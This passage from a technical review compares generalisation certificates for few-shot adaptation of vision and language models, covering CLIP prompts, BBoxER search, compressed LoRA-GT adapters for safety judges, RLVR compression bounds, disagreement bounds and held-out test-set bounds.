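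With 20 images per class from CIFAR-10, or 200 in all, the certificate fell from 167.5% with equal weights to 63.4% with the language-model prior. The 63.4% figure implies a complexity penalty of about 140 nats. It is well below the 90% error of guessing but far above the measured error of 13.8%.

A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features had a much lower error, 3.8%, but its certificate was vacuous, at 259%. As with STEEL on flowers, choosing a prompt instead gives up accuracy for a useful certificate. Prompts have little capacity to memorise training labels. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, training and test accuracy fell together, unlike in the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained.

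These certificates assume that CLIP was not trained on the certifying images. Akinwande and colleagues point out that they could not check this because CLIP's training data are not public. The same doubt applies to every certificate for CLIP on a public dataset, including STEEL's, but it would not apply to photographs that a clinic takes after the model's release.

#### Which certificate came first?

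In February 2025, Rezk and colleagues described STEEL as the first practical demonstration of non-vacuous bounds for low-shot learning in large language and vision models. In May 2025, Kim and colleagues claimed the first non-trivial guarantees from as few as 100 examples. Henry Gouk is an author of both papers. STEEL was presented at ICML in 2026 as *Weight-Space Learning for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning*, and the lay summary of that version still describes its guarantees as the first meaningful ones in the few-shot setting.

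The certificate from 200 CIFAR-10 images dates from October 2023, before either paper. However, some of STEEL's certificates use only 20 examples.

### Better priors for prompts

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, from October 2025, further reduces the bound's penalty on a prompt by using an introductory text. The prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt after this text. The task is to decide whether an online comment is hate speech, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and an automatic search rewrites the prompt over 200 steps. One version of the prior has no introduction, another has one that states the task is to label hate speech, and a third has a long text that the researchers optimised to make successful prompts from an earlier search more probable.

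The certificates hold at 90% confidence.

| Goal of the search | Introduction | Cost (nats) | Training error | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | States the task | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| Low certificate | None | 44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88.2% |
| Low certificate | States the task | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Low certificate | Optimised | 28.9 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 69.5% |

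The search for accuracy produced a long question listing race, religion and other characteristics. The prompt "Is this hate speech?", which is very predictable once the introduction has named the task, had the best certificate. It also had a lower test error than the long question, but the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap.

The 46.8% certificate comes from an approximation to the Seeger form, and solving that form numerically with the same 160 examples gives 37.0%. However, the search tested promising prompts on more examples than others, so the sample size depended on earlier results, and the researchers tried three introductions. Accounting for both with a union bound over 160 sample sizes and three introductions adds 6.2 nats and raises the certificate to about 41%. In addition, the optimised introduction's certificate is valid only if the earlier search used different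 examples.

A person could also write the prompt. The researchers' own question, "Does this input contain hate speech?", had a training error of 20% in one run. If it had the same error rate on 160 examples, Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper limit of 28.5% on its true error at 90% confidence. This limit needs no allowance for learning because the prompt is written beforehand.

### Counting what a search can learn

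Even without a list of candidates, an engineer can limit how many models a search could produce. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models with a method called BBoxER. At each step, an evolutionary algorithm proposes a change to some of the model's parameters. The changed model is tested on the whole training set and compared with the best version so far. The algorithm is told only whether the new version is better or worse, and receives no examples, gradients or scores.

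If the engineer fixes the algorithm and its random seed beforehand, the final model depends only on the sequence of results. After $b$ comparisons with two possible outcomes each, there are at most $2^b$ possible final models. Labiad and colleagues apply the union bound to all of them, which gives a certified gap of

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on how many parameters the algorithm changes. The engineer can also run three searches of 150 steps and keep the best result. This only triples the number of possible models, so it adds 1.1 nats to the bound's complexity term compared with a single search.

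Labiad and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 7,473 training examples. The formula gives a gap of 8.5 percentage points for 150 comparisons at 95% confidence. Over five runs of 150 comparisons each, average accuracy on new problems rose from 80.0% to 82.9% for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, but only from 55.0% to 55.2% for the base version of Llama 3.1-8B.

This experiment used far more examples than a low-shot one would. With 100 examples, 20 comparisons give a gap of 29.6 points, and 20 are unlikely to improve a model much if 150 barely do. Choosing among 20,000 adapters, as STEEL does, gives about the same gap as 14 comparisons. STEEL improves the model more for a gap of that size because it chooses from plausible adapters produced by earlier tasks, while BBoxER proposes random changes.

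### Rebuilding a model from a few examples

Leblanc and colleagues also limit the choice, using sample compression. If an engineer can rebuild a model exactly from a few of its training examples, the remaining examples serve as a test set for it. The penalty accounts for the number of ways to pick those few. Picking 4 examples out of 200 allows about 65 million choices, which adds 18 nats to the penalty. The engineer can include a short binary message, and each bit adds $\ln 2$ nats.

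A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs another network's parameters, does the rebuilding. Leblanc and colleagues train it on earlier tasks, together with networks that pick the examples and write the message. Their experiment closest to low-shot learning used pairs of classes from CIFAR-100, with about 100 earlier tasks and at most 200 examples for each new one. Keeping four examples gave an average certificate of 60.0% and a test error of 37.4%. Adding a 128-bit message and keeping only one example lowered the test error to 30.5% but raised the certificate to 74.5%.

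Both certificates are worse than a coin toss and worse than the 54.4% for a network that ignores the new examples. With up to 2,000 examples per task, the same approach gave a certificate of 28.0% and a test error of 15.5% for telling pairs of handwritten digits apart.

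## Can a fine-tuned model be certified by compressing what it learned?

An engineer can train an adapter by ordinary gradient descent, compress it and certify the compressed version. The certified gap depends on the compressed adapter's size in bits. Lotfi and colleagues certified whole language models this way, using billions of tokens of training text. In November 2026, Lamb and colleagues obtained useful certificates from as few as 792 labelled examples by shrinking the adapter to about 80 bits.

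### A safety judge adapted with 80 bits

The models in this study are judges, which companies use as filters. A judge classifies a prompt, another language model's answer, or both as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are two families of language models trained for this task. An organisation with its own rules about what counts as unsafe can label some examples and fine-tune a judge on them by training an adapter. The judge already detects most harmful content, so the adapter may not have to learn much.

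Ordinary LoRA is still far too large. For the smaller Llama Guard model, with 1 billion parameters, the smallest LoRA adapter takes up about 810,000 bits after compression. Lamb and colleagues therefore start from TinyLoRA, which trains far fewer numbers. It first splits each frozen weight matrix into its main directions, by a standard method called singular value decomposition. It then changes how the matrix combines a few of these directions:

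$$W=W_0+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the frozen matrix $W_0$, and the small matrices $P_i$ are random but reproducible from a seed. Training sets only the $u$ numbers $v_i$. In the "tied" version, all the matrices in a layer share the same $v_i$. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so with $u=1$ the whole tied adapter consists of 32 numbers.

After training, the researchers round each number to −1, 0 or 1, which takes 2 bits, and multiply it by a scale to restore roughly its original size. Storing a separate 16-bit scale for each layer takes 512 bits, compared with 64 bits for the numbers themselves. Their own variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for all the layers, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

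### What 80 bits cost with 792 examples

For an adapter of $b$ bits, Lamb and colleagues use a code that gives a penalty, including the cost of encoding the length, of

$$\big(b+\lfloor\log_2 b\rfloor+2\lfloor\log_2(\lfloor\log_2 b\rfloor+1)\rfloor+1\big)\ln 2$$

nats, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For 80 bits, this comes to $80+6+4+1=91$ bits, or 63 nats. For 576 bits, it comes to 592 bits, or 410 nats.

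The certificate comes from a version of Catoni's bound that lets the engineer optimise its free parameter on the sample. This version gives the same result as the Seeger form, with a confidence term of 6.7 nats for 792 examples at 95% confidence. If the judge misclassifies 15% of the training examples, the certified upper bound on its error is 33.5% with one shared scale and 64.7% with 32 separate scales. Random guessing between the judge's two possible answers would give an expected error of 50%, so only the shared-scale certificate guarantees better performance than guessing.

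The real description is slightly longer than 80 bits because it also includes the random seed, a bit that records whether a general-purpose compressor made the file shorter, and up to 5 bits for the choice of adapter settings. The published certificate for this judge on the 792 examples is 38.2%, which suggests a training error of about 17%.

A shorter code would lower the certificate. There are $3^{32}$ ways to set 32 numbers that can each take three values, and 65,536 possible scales. Giving each combination equal prior weight reduces the penalty from 63 nats to 46. With the Occam bound, which also has a smaller confidence term, the certificate in the worked example falls from 33.5% to 30.2%.

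The certificate applies to a single compressed judge that an organisation could deploy. The method uses all the labelled examples for both training and certification. The judge must not have been trained on these examples beforehand, and Lamb and colleagues write that they know of no such overlap.

### Certificates on the two small datasets

Lamb and colleagues tested five judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets:

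- Egida, with 792 training examples, contains attempts to trick language models into giving harmful answers, together with the answers of ten models.
- OpenAI Moderation, with 1,344, contains only users' prompts.
- Aegis 2.0, with 28,984, contains conversations in which the prompt, the answer or both may be unsafe.
- BeaverTails, with 300,567, contains answers to users' questions.

The table gives the results for the two small datasets.

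| Judge | Egida: LoRA test error | Egida: LoRA-GT test error | Egida: LoRA-GT certificate | Moderation: LoRA test error | Moderation: LoRA-GT test error | Moderation: LoRA-GT certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.7% | 16.8% | 36.7% | 11.6% | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 11.2% | 20.4% | 39.5% | 11.0% | 20.2% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 8.7% | 17.3% | 36.1% | 9.8% | 14.9% | 29.8% |
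| Llama Guard 3 8B | 11.2% | 14.3% | 38.2% | 8.0% | 13.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 9.7% | 15.8% | 36.0% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 26.5% |

All ten certificates are better than a coin toss. They are also much lower than those for LoRA-XS, which range from 88.5% to 99.6% on these datasets. LoRA-XS trains more numbers than TinyLoRA but fewer than LoRA.

The loss of accuracy is considerable on these two datasets, although Lamb and colleagues describe it as generally slight. Averaged over the five judges, test error rises from about 10% with LoRA to 17% on Egida and 16% on OpenAI Moderation. The comparison slightly favours LoRA, because the researchers picked the LoRA settings with the lowest test error. The Egida test set has only 196 examples, so the results for individual judges are imprecise.

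The certificates also don't show that fine-tuning was worthwhile. For a judge used without fine-tuning, Hoeffding's inequality would add only 4.3 percentage points to the error rate measured on 792 labelled examples. An unadapted judge with a 31% error rate on the Egida examples would therefore have a lower certified error bound than any of the five adapted ones, but the results tables don't include the unadapted judges. Similarly, if fewer than a quarter of the moderation prompts were unsafe, a filter that let everything through would have a lower error rate than any of the moderation certificates guarantees.

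The size of the judge hardly affects the certificate, because the frozen parameters don't count towards the description length. On Egida, the certificates for the smallest and largest Qwen3Guard models differ by less than a percentage point.

### Why more data does not rescue LoRA

The researchers certified two kinds of risk for the five judges on the four datasets, 40 cases in total. LoRA-GT has the lowest certificate in every case, and ordinary LoRA's certificates are all vacuous.

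Even on BeaverTails, with its 300,567 examples, the smallest LoRA adapter takes up 0.8 million bits, or more than two bits per example, and the largest takes up 28 million. With a training error of around 15%, the formula would give the smallest adapter a certificate of more than 90%. That is below 100%, as Seeger certificates always are, but much worse than a coin toss.

LoRA-GT gives certificates between 16.9% and 22.6% on BeaverTails, each less than 2 percentage points above the judge's test error. That test error is 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than with LoRA. Most of the increase is present before rounding, so it comes from training so few numbers.

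On Aegis, four of the five certificates are between 17.8% and 23.5%, and the fifth, for Llama Guard 3 1B, is 32.2%. That model's test error is 28.2% with LoRA-GT, compared with 11.8% with LoRA. LoRA-GT evidently trains too few parameters to adapt this judge well, and a better proof would not fix that.

### Certificates for the judge's confidence

A judge can also output a probability that the content is unsafe. An organisation might block answers above 90% and send those between 50% and 90% to a human reviewer, which works well only if the probabilities are accurate. Lamb and colleagues therefore also certify the Brier risk, the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the correct label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). A judge that outputs 0.9 scores 0.01 if the content is unsafe and 0.81 if it is safe.

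With LoRA-GT, the certified upper limits on the Brier risk are:

- 0.307 to 0.337 on Egida,
- 0.217 to 0.267 on OpenAI Moderation,
- 0.142 to 0.224 on Aegis,
- 0.129 to 0.160 on BeaverTails.

A judge that always answers "50%" has a Brier risk of 0.25. All five Egida certificates are worse than that, as is one of the five for OpenAI Moderation. So with under 1,000 examples, the method can certify that a judge's yes-or-no answers are better than guessing, but not that its probabilities are.

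Even the best of these certificates only loosely limits the calibration error, which is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. The Brier risk is the sum of this error and a term that can't be negative, so a limit on the risk also limits the calibration error. But a limit of 0.129 still allows a typical gap of up to 36 percentage points. The true calibration error is probably far smaller, since much of the Brier risk comes from examples that are hard to classify.

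### When more compression hurts

Rounding makes the description shorter but changes the judge's answers. If numbers can only be rounded to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale, the smallest scale that can represent the largest number turns every number less than a third its size into zero. Lamb and colleagues search for a smaller scale, which caps a few of the largest numbers but preserves more of the small ones. On average, training error then rises by 6.5 percentage points instead of 12.5. With 4 bits per number, it rises by 0.4 points.

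Whether the extra bits help depends on the sample size. Using 4 bits instead of 2 for each of the 32 numbers adds 64 bits to the description. If the training error stayed at 15%, this would raise the certificate by 6.3 points with 792 examples and by 0.2 points with 300,567. On average, 2 bits gave the lowest certificates on the two small datasets and 4 bits on the two large ones.

### Could the method work with 100 examples?

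The smallest sample in the study is about eight times as large as the clinic's 100 photographs. With 100 examples, an 80-bit adapter and a training error of 15%, the certificate would be 71%. Even with no training errors it would be 49.8%, barely better than a coin toss. At a training error of 15%, the engineer would need about 260 examples to get the certificate below 50%.

A still smaller adapter might be enough for a simple task. TinyLoRA can train as little as one number for an entire model. If that number took 16 bits and the model made 15 errors on the 100 photographs, the Occam bound would give a certificate of 39%. The engineer would need an eye model already close to what the clinic wants, since a single number can only move its weights along one fixed line.

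### Certificates for reinforcement learning

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) applies compression to a different kind of training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes answers to problems and a program checks them, for example by running tests on code. Training makes the kinds of answers that pass more likely. The paper's certificate is a lower limit on accuracy instead of an upper limit on error.

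The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it may solve a problem once and fail the next time. Zhu and colleagues handle this with the Gumbel-max trick. Before each token, they add independent noise to the model's score for every possible token, then take the token with the highest total. If the noise comes from the right distribution, each token has exactly the same probability as in ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the model, so they can treat the noise in the proof as a second random sample, alongside the problems.

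Suppose the engineer has $n$ training problems and a trained update of $C$ bits, and measures accuracy on $n_0$ randomly chosen training problems with $k$ answers to each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the accuracy on new problems is at least the measured accuracy minus

$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(3/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2n_0}}.$$

The last term accounts for measuring accuracy on only some of the training problems. The researchers used 4,096 problems and 64 answers per problem, which makes this term 2.2 percentage points.

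#### Training a large adapter and certifying a small one

With about 500,000 problems, keeping the penalty to around 10 points requires an update of at most a few kilobytes. The same researchers estimate in *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a post on the newsletter ddkang, that this is less than a five-hundredth the size of the smallest LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, the 4-billion-parameter model they used.

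Training such a small update directly by reinforcement learning works poorly, because the reward only indicates whether each complete answer was right. Zhu and colleagues therefore first train a teacher with an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 64, then use it to train a student with TinyLoRA. The student generates its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide a training signal at each token. The size of the teacher doesn't affect the certificate, which depends only on the finished student.

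The student has 3,984 trained parameters, each rounded to one of five values. It keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy and is on average about 14,800 times more compressible. Without the teacher, the certified accuracy is about 15 percentage points lower on average.

As with the safety judges, compression can go too far. According to ddkang, rounding to two values ruins every version of the student, while rounding to many values lengthens the description faster than it improves accuracy.

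#### Certified and measured accuracy

The certified accuracy is between 6 and 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and between 9 and 51 points above the original model's. The last column of the table gives the certified gap for each subject, calculated from the formula at 95% confidence.

| Subject | Training problems | Description of the update (bits) | Certified gap (percentage points) |
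|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The update for programming needs less than half as many bits as the one for mathematics, although both have the same number of trained values. More than 80% of the values for programming round to the same near-zero number, so they take few bits to store. Database queries have the smallest gap because they have by far the most training problems.

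For database queries, Zhu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 56% and a measured accuracy of 64%, compared with 4% for the original model. They say they calculated the 56% from the training reward, which is −1 for a malformed query, 0 for a wrong one and 1 for a correct one. But that reward has a range of 2, which doubles the penalty to about 12 points, so the formula can certify at most 52%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong would allow up to 58%. The 4% probably understates the original model's ability, because queries outside the required answer format count as failures.

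The researchers also tested each student on the other three subjects, using labelled problems from the new subject. Because the student was already fixed, the result is an ordinary test-set bound. In nine of the 12 combinations, the certified accuracy was higher than the original model's accuracy.

None of this would work with few examples. With 100 problems, even the 3,426-bit programming update would have a certified gap of more than 300 percentage points.

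### Certifying a simpler model in its place

Compression certifies the compressed model, which is often less accurate than the one the engineer would like to use. *Bound to Disagree* extends a certificate from a simple model, called the surrogate, to any other model without changing how that model was trained. Whenever the preferred model is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two models disagree. Therefore

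$$L(f)\ \le\ L(h)+\Pr[\,f(x)\ne h(x)\,],$$

where $f$ is the preferred model and $h$ is the surrogate. The engineer needs labelled examples to certify $h$, but can measure the disagreement on unlabelled data that neither model was trained on. Suppose the two models disagree on 50 of 1,000 unlabelled photographs. With 95% confidence, they disagree on at most about 6.3% of all photographs. If the surrogate's certificate is 30%, the preferred model's is 36.3%. Two 95% limits give 90% confidence overall.

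#### A better model with a worse certificate

The inequality counts every disagreement with the surrogate as an error by the preferred model, even when that model is right and the surrogate is wrong. The preferred model's certificate is therefore always higher than the surrogate's, even if its actual error is much lower.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the preferred model is a standard image network with a test error of 5.8%. The surrogate is a compressed model with a test error of 15.0% and a certificate of 20.2%. The resulting certificate for the preferred model is 35.1%. The two error rates differ by 9.1 percentage points, so the models must disagree on at least that share of the photographs. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore at least 24.1%, and collecting more data could never bring the certificate from this surrogate below that.

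The results are much better on MNIST, where both models are accurate. The preferred model has a test error of 0.5% and, using a compressed surrogate, a certificate of 3.5% at 99% confidence. Two earlier methods that also leave the network unchanged gave 86.6% and a vacuous figure in the hundreds of millions of per cent.

The compressed surrogates in these experiments learn very little from the examples used to certify them. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained the surrogate on half of the training set, then added an adapter of only about 0.03 KB. They report that the adapter improved the surrogate marginally, if at all. The lowest certificates, 1.8% on MNIST and 17.4% on CIFAR-10, came from surrogates trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. The method can therefore use either an ordinary test-set bound or a bound computed from training data.

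#### Using it with few labels

The experiments in *Bound to Disagree* used thousands of labelled examples, but the method could start from any low-shot certificate. STEEL is one possible source of surrogates. On flower photographs, its adapters had a median certificate of 40% but were 11 percentage points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, which had no useful certificate of its own.

The two kinds of model must disagree on at least 11% of the photographs. The certificate for the fine-tuned model would therefore be at least about 51%, plus an allowance for the finite number of unlabelled photographs. That is still well below the 80% error of guessing among five flowers. A clinic with 100 labelled photographs and thousands of unlabelled ones could use the same method. It could then use its most accurate model, but with a weaker guarantee than the surrogate has.

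The disagreement limit is also useful by itself. *Bound to Disagree* applies it to two language models, comparing each with a copy whose weights are rounded to 4 bits. In the best results, the limit was about 2%. An engineer who had certified the original model could certify the rounded copy without any new labels by adding about 2 percentage points to the original's certificate.

### Limiting how far training can move the model

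Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, also leave the trained model unchanged, but need no surrogate. They use algorithmic stability, the property that replacing one training example hardly changes what the model learns. A stable method can't depend much on the peculiarities of any single example, so its expected generalisation gap is small.

Abstract Gradient Training measures stability by keeping an interval for every parameter throughout the training run. Each interval contains all the values that the parameter could have reached if up to $k$ training examples had been replaced by any others. These intervals are then used to bound how much the model's loss could vary. The intervals include every reachable model but also many unreachable ones, so the bound is valid but may be far too high.

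This calculation describes stability near one sample, but the theory requires an average over all possible samples. To account for this, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also consider samples with many replacements, giving less weight to those that differ more from the real one. They multiply the largest weighted result by a correction factor, which is about 3.9 for any sample size with their default setting and 95% confidence.

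#### What the limit covers

The result bounds the average gap over all the samples the engineer might have collected. It doesn't directly bound the gap of the model trained on the sample the engineer actually has, so it is not a certificate in the sense used for the other methods. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker sketch a version that does cover this model, but its bound is looser.

The experiments used small networks trained on artificial data and handwritten digits, and classification layers trained on top of larger image and language models. One task was to detect hate speech on Twitter using features from Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The limits were orders of magnitude lower than those from earlier methods with valid proofs, but they rose with the number of layers and training steps because the intervals widen at each step. Capping the size of each training update lowered the limits.

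#### Why few labels are a problem here

One version of the method averages over typical inputs and requires a separate labelled validation set. With 100 validation examples, its allowance for sampling error is at least 8.7% of the loss's range. The correction factor raises this to about a third of the range, even if replacing training examples has no effect on the model. An engineer with 100 spare labelled examples would do better to test the finished model on them, which requires an allowance of 12 percentage points.

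Another version needs no validation set, but it has to cover the worst possible input, which may be nothing like the real data. A small training sample also makes the intervals wider. With the default setting, the replacements that matter most are about $\sqrt n$ in number, which is 1% of a sample of 10,000 but 10% of the clinic's 100 photographs. The clinic's intervals would therefore have to contain every model that could result from replacing ten photographs with arbitrary images and labels.

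## Does a certificate do better than holding out test data?

The clinic's engineer has a much simpler option than any of these methods, which is to set aside some of the labelled photographs, fine-tune on the rest in whatever way works best, and count the model's errors on the ones set aside. Those photographs had no influence on the model, so the model counts as fixed before they were seen, and the error limit is valid for a network of any size. With 100 examples, this often gives a lower limit than a certificate computed from the training data, but it leaves fewer examples for training.

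### Two bounds for a test set

Suppose the model makes $k$ errors on $m$ held-out examples. For a true error rate of $p$, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The binomial tail bound is the highest $p$ at which the chance of making $k$ errors or fewer is still at least $\delta$:

$$\bar e(m,k,\delta)=\max\Big\{p:\ \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom mi p^i(1-p)^{m-i}\ \ge\ \delta\Big\}.$$

When every answer is simply right or wrong, no test-set bound is tighter, as Foong and colleagues point out. The Chernoff bound is easier to analyse but looser:

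$$\mathrm{kl}\Big(\frac km\,\Big\|\,L(h)\Big)\ \le\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

If the model makes no errors, both bounds equal $1-\delta^{1/m}$. At 95% confidence, this certifies an error of at most 2.95% with 100 held-out examples and at most 5.8% with 50.

| Observed errors | Binomial tail | Chernoff | PAC-Bayes with zero divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 2.95% | 2.95% | 5.8% |
| 8 of 100 | 14.0% | 16.3% | 20.6% |
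| 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 10.7% |
| 4 of 50 | 17.4% | 20.6% | 26.7% |

The last column uses Maurer's version of the Seeger form. The slightly looser version that Kim and colleagues use gives 7.4% instead of 5.8% when there are no errors on 100 examples.

The PAC-Bayes limits for 100 examples equal the Chernoff limits for 50, because $\ln(2\sqrt{100}/0.05)$ is exactly twice $\ln(1/0.05)$. An engineer who uses PAC-Bayes on all 100 photographs but learns nothing from them therefore gets the same limit as one who tests a model on only 50. Learning anything from the photographs raises the PAC-Bayes limit unless it also reduces the errors.

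### How many held-out examples is a certificate worth?

The same comparison works for other methods, because the Chernoff bound and the small-kl certificates all limit the kl between the observed and true error rates. For a test set of $m$ examples at 95% confidence, the limit is $3.0/m$ nats. For a certificate from $n$ training examples, it is $C/n$, where $C$ is the total penalty, including the confidence term. If the observed error rates are the same, the two methods give the same bound on the true error rate when $m = 3.0\,n/C$.

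| Method | Labelled examples | Total penalty (nats) | Held-out examples giving the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 20 merges | 100 | 6.0 | 50 |
| Task-wise merging on EuroSAT | 100 | 11.0 | 27 |
| STEEL, 20,000 adapters | 80 | 12.9 | 19 |
| LoRA-GT safety judge, 80-bit adapter | 792 | 69.8 | 34 |

Instead of using STEEL, an engineer could test on 19 of the 80 photographs and train on the other 61. This allows ordinary fine-tuning, which STEEL's proof does not. On the flower dataset, fine-tuning on all 80 photographs was 95.9% accurate. Suppose fine-tuning on 61 works less well, and the model gets two of the 19 test photographs wrong. The binomial tail limit on its error rate would be 29.6%, while STEEL's median certificate was 40%, or about 37% in the small-kl form.

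### What a test set costs in accuracy

Shimabucoro and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when trained on slightly fewer examples. Each task had five classes, with five labelled images per class. Five-fold cross-validation means training five models, each on 20 of the 25 images, and testing each on the five left out. For four of the five learning methods, the average accuracy was 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points below that of models trained on all 25. The fifth method, MAML, showed no such loss.

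Holding out a fifth of the sample made the model only slightly worse, but five test images are too few to give a useful upper limit on its error rate. Even if the model gets all five right, the limit is 45%. Lowering it to a useful level requires holding out many more examples, which can make the model much worse.

### The tightest bounds for 30 to 60 examples

Foong and colleagues asked how tight each kind of bound could be if everything else were optimised for it. They generated artificial classification tasks with two classes and a single number as each input. For each bound, they trained a separate learning algorithm on 80,000 of these tasks to produce models whose bounds were as low as possible. For the PAC-Bayes bounds, the algorithm also learned how to choose the prior. They then compared the bounds on 1,024 new tasks, at 90% confidence.

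The researchers used between 0% and 80% of the sample to learn the prior or, for the test-set bounds, to train the model. At 40%, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. The binomial tail bound was the tightest overall, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing. Choosing the best split after seeing the results would strictly require a further correction, which they left out for all the bounds.

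At the 40% split, the test-set method gave the best guarantee, but its model had roughly twice the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes model. It had learned from only 12 of the 30 examples. A clinic in this position would have to choose between a model that is more accurate on average and one for which it can prove a lower error limit.

A clinic would also find the PAC-Bayes result harder to reproduce, because it depended on thousands of similar tasks, while the binomial tail bound needs only the number of errors and the size of the test set. Foong and colleagues mention an earlier comparison by Langford, on datasets of about 145 examples, in which test-set bounds were tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds.

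### Why PAC-Bayes does not reach the binomial tail

Most PAC-Bayes proofs follow the same pattern. They use a convex function $\Delta$ to measure the distance between the empirical and true risks, and show that

$$\Delta\big(\hat L(Q),L(Q)\big)\ \le\ \frac1n\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{\mathcal I_\Delta(n)}{\delta}\right].$$

$\mathcal I_\Delta(n)$ is the largest possible average of $e^{n\Delta}$ over random samples for a fixed model. Using the small kl as $\Delta$ gives Maurer's version, where $\mathcal I_\Delta(n)$ is at most $2\sqrt n$. A function that grows faster than the kl would give a tighter bound if the right-hand side stayed the same, but it also makes $\mathcal I_\Delta(n)$ larger.

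Foong and colleagues prove that the increase always cancels the gain. Any suitable $\Delta$ exceeds the kl by at most $\frac1n\ln\mathcal I_\Delta(n)$, which is exactly what the right-hand side adds. No choice of $\Delta$ can therefore give a lower limit than the one obtained by solving

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big)=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This formula is the Seeger form without its extra logarithmic term. When the posterior equals the prior, it reduces to the Chernoff test-set bound. The binomial tail bound is tighter than the Chernoff bound whenever there is at least one error, by 2.3 percentage points for 8 errors on 100 examples. PAC-Bayes bounds of this kind therefore start at a disadvantage even before the model learns anything. Foong and colleagues conclude that matching the best test-set bounds on small samples will take a new proof technique. They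 leave open whether the formula without the logarithmic term is a valid bound.

### A bad estimate is not an invalid limit

Kim and colleagues argue for certificates partly on the grounds that standard validation methods "fail catastrophically" with few examples. They cite Shimabucoro and colleagues, who compared several estimates of accuracy with the model's accuracy on a much larger test set. On average:

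- a single held-out set missed by 7 to 27 percentage points, depending on the dataset and learning method,
- five-fold cross-validation missed by 5 to 14,
- leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one image at a time, missed by 10 to 53,
- bootstrapping, which trains on images drawn at random with replacement and tests on those not drawn, missed by 11 to 43.

On one of the datasets, every combination of learning method and estimate had at least a 50% chance of missing the true accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Leave-one-out did badly partly because it always tests the model on the removed image, whose class now has fewer training examples than the others. For MAML, this gave estimates of 15% to 17% when the true accuracies were between 47% and 70%.

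These results concern point estimates, which are single best guesses at the accuracy, so they don't show that confidence limits fail. If a model is 70% accurate and the engineer tests it on five images, the observed accuracy will differ from the true accuracy by 17 percentage points on average through chance alone. The binomial tail bound allows for this chance error. If all five answers are right, the point estimate is 100% accuracy, while the bound gives a valid guarantee of only 55%, which is too weak to be useful.

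Cross-validation is harder to turn into a guarantee. It averages the results of several models that share most of their training data, and the engineer will deploy none of them. The binomial formula therefore doesn't apply to the combined error count.

### Comparisons on merged models and safety judges

For task-wise merging of image models, Kim and colleagues compared their bound, whose prior is learned from half the sample, with a test-set bound computed by merging on one half and testing on the other. They report that the learned prior usually gives the better certificate, which they attribute to using all the data for learning. They describe the test-set bound as a Chernoff bound, so the comparison probably didn't use the tighter binomial tail.

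The size of the PAC-Bayes penalty makes this result surprising for small samples. With 100 labelled images, both methods compute their bound on 50, but the PAC-Bayes penalty is at least 6.9 nats and the Chernoff penalty is 3.0. If the merged model gets 20% of those 50 images wrong, its PAC-Bayes certificate is at least 45%. A separately tested model could get 28% wrong and have a Chernoff limit of 45%, or get 32% wrong and have a binomial tail limit slightly below that. To give a tighter certificate, the learned prior would need an observed error rate at least 8 points lower than the separately tested model's. The required gap shrinks as the sample grows.

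A test-set bound also applies to one fixed model, so it needs no correction for drawing models at random. Kim and colleagues added that correction for Gibbs predictors in the latest version of their paper. With 1,000 draws, the corrected limits on the five main image tasks are all still below 100%, ranging from 37.4% to 84.4%.

In an appendix on their safety judges, Lamb and colleagues compare PAC-Bayes certificates computed from the full training set with Chernoff bounds computed from held-out data, using between 0.1% and 50% of the training examples as the held-out set. PAC-Bayes was better when the held-out share was very small, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The test-set bound became better once about 10% of the examples were held out on these two datasets, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two methods were always within 3 points of each other.

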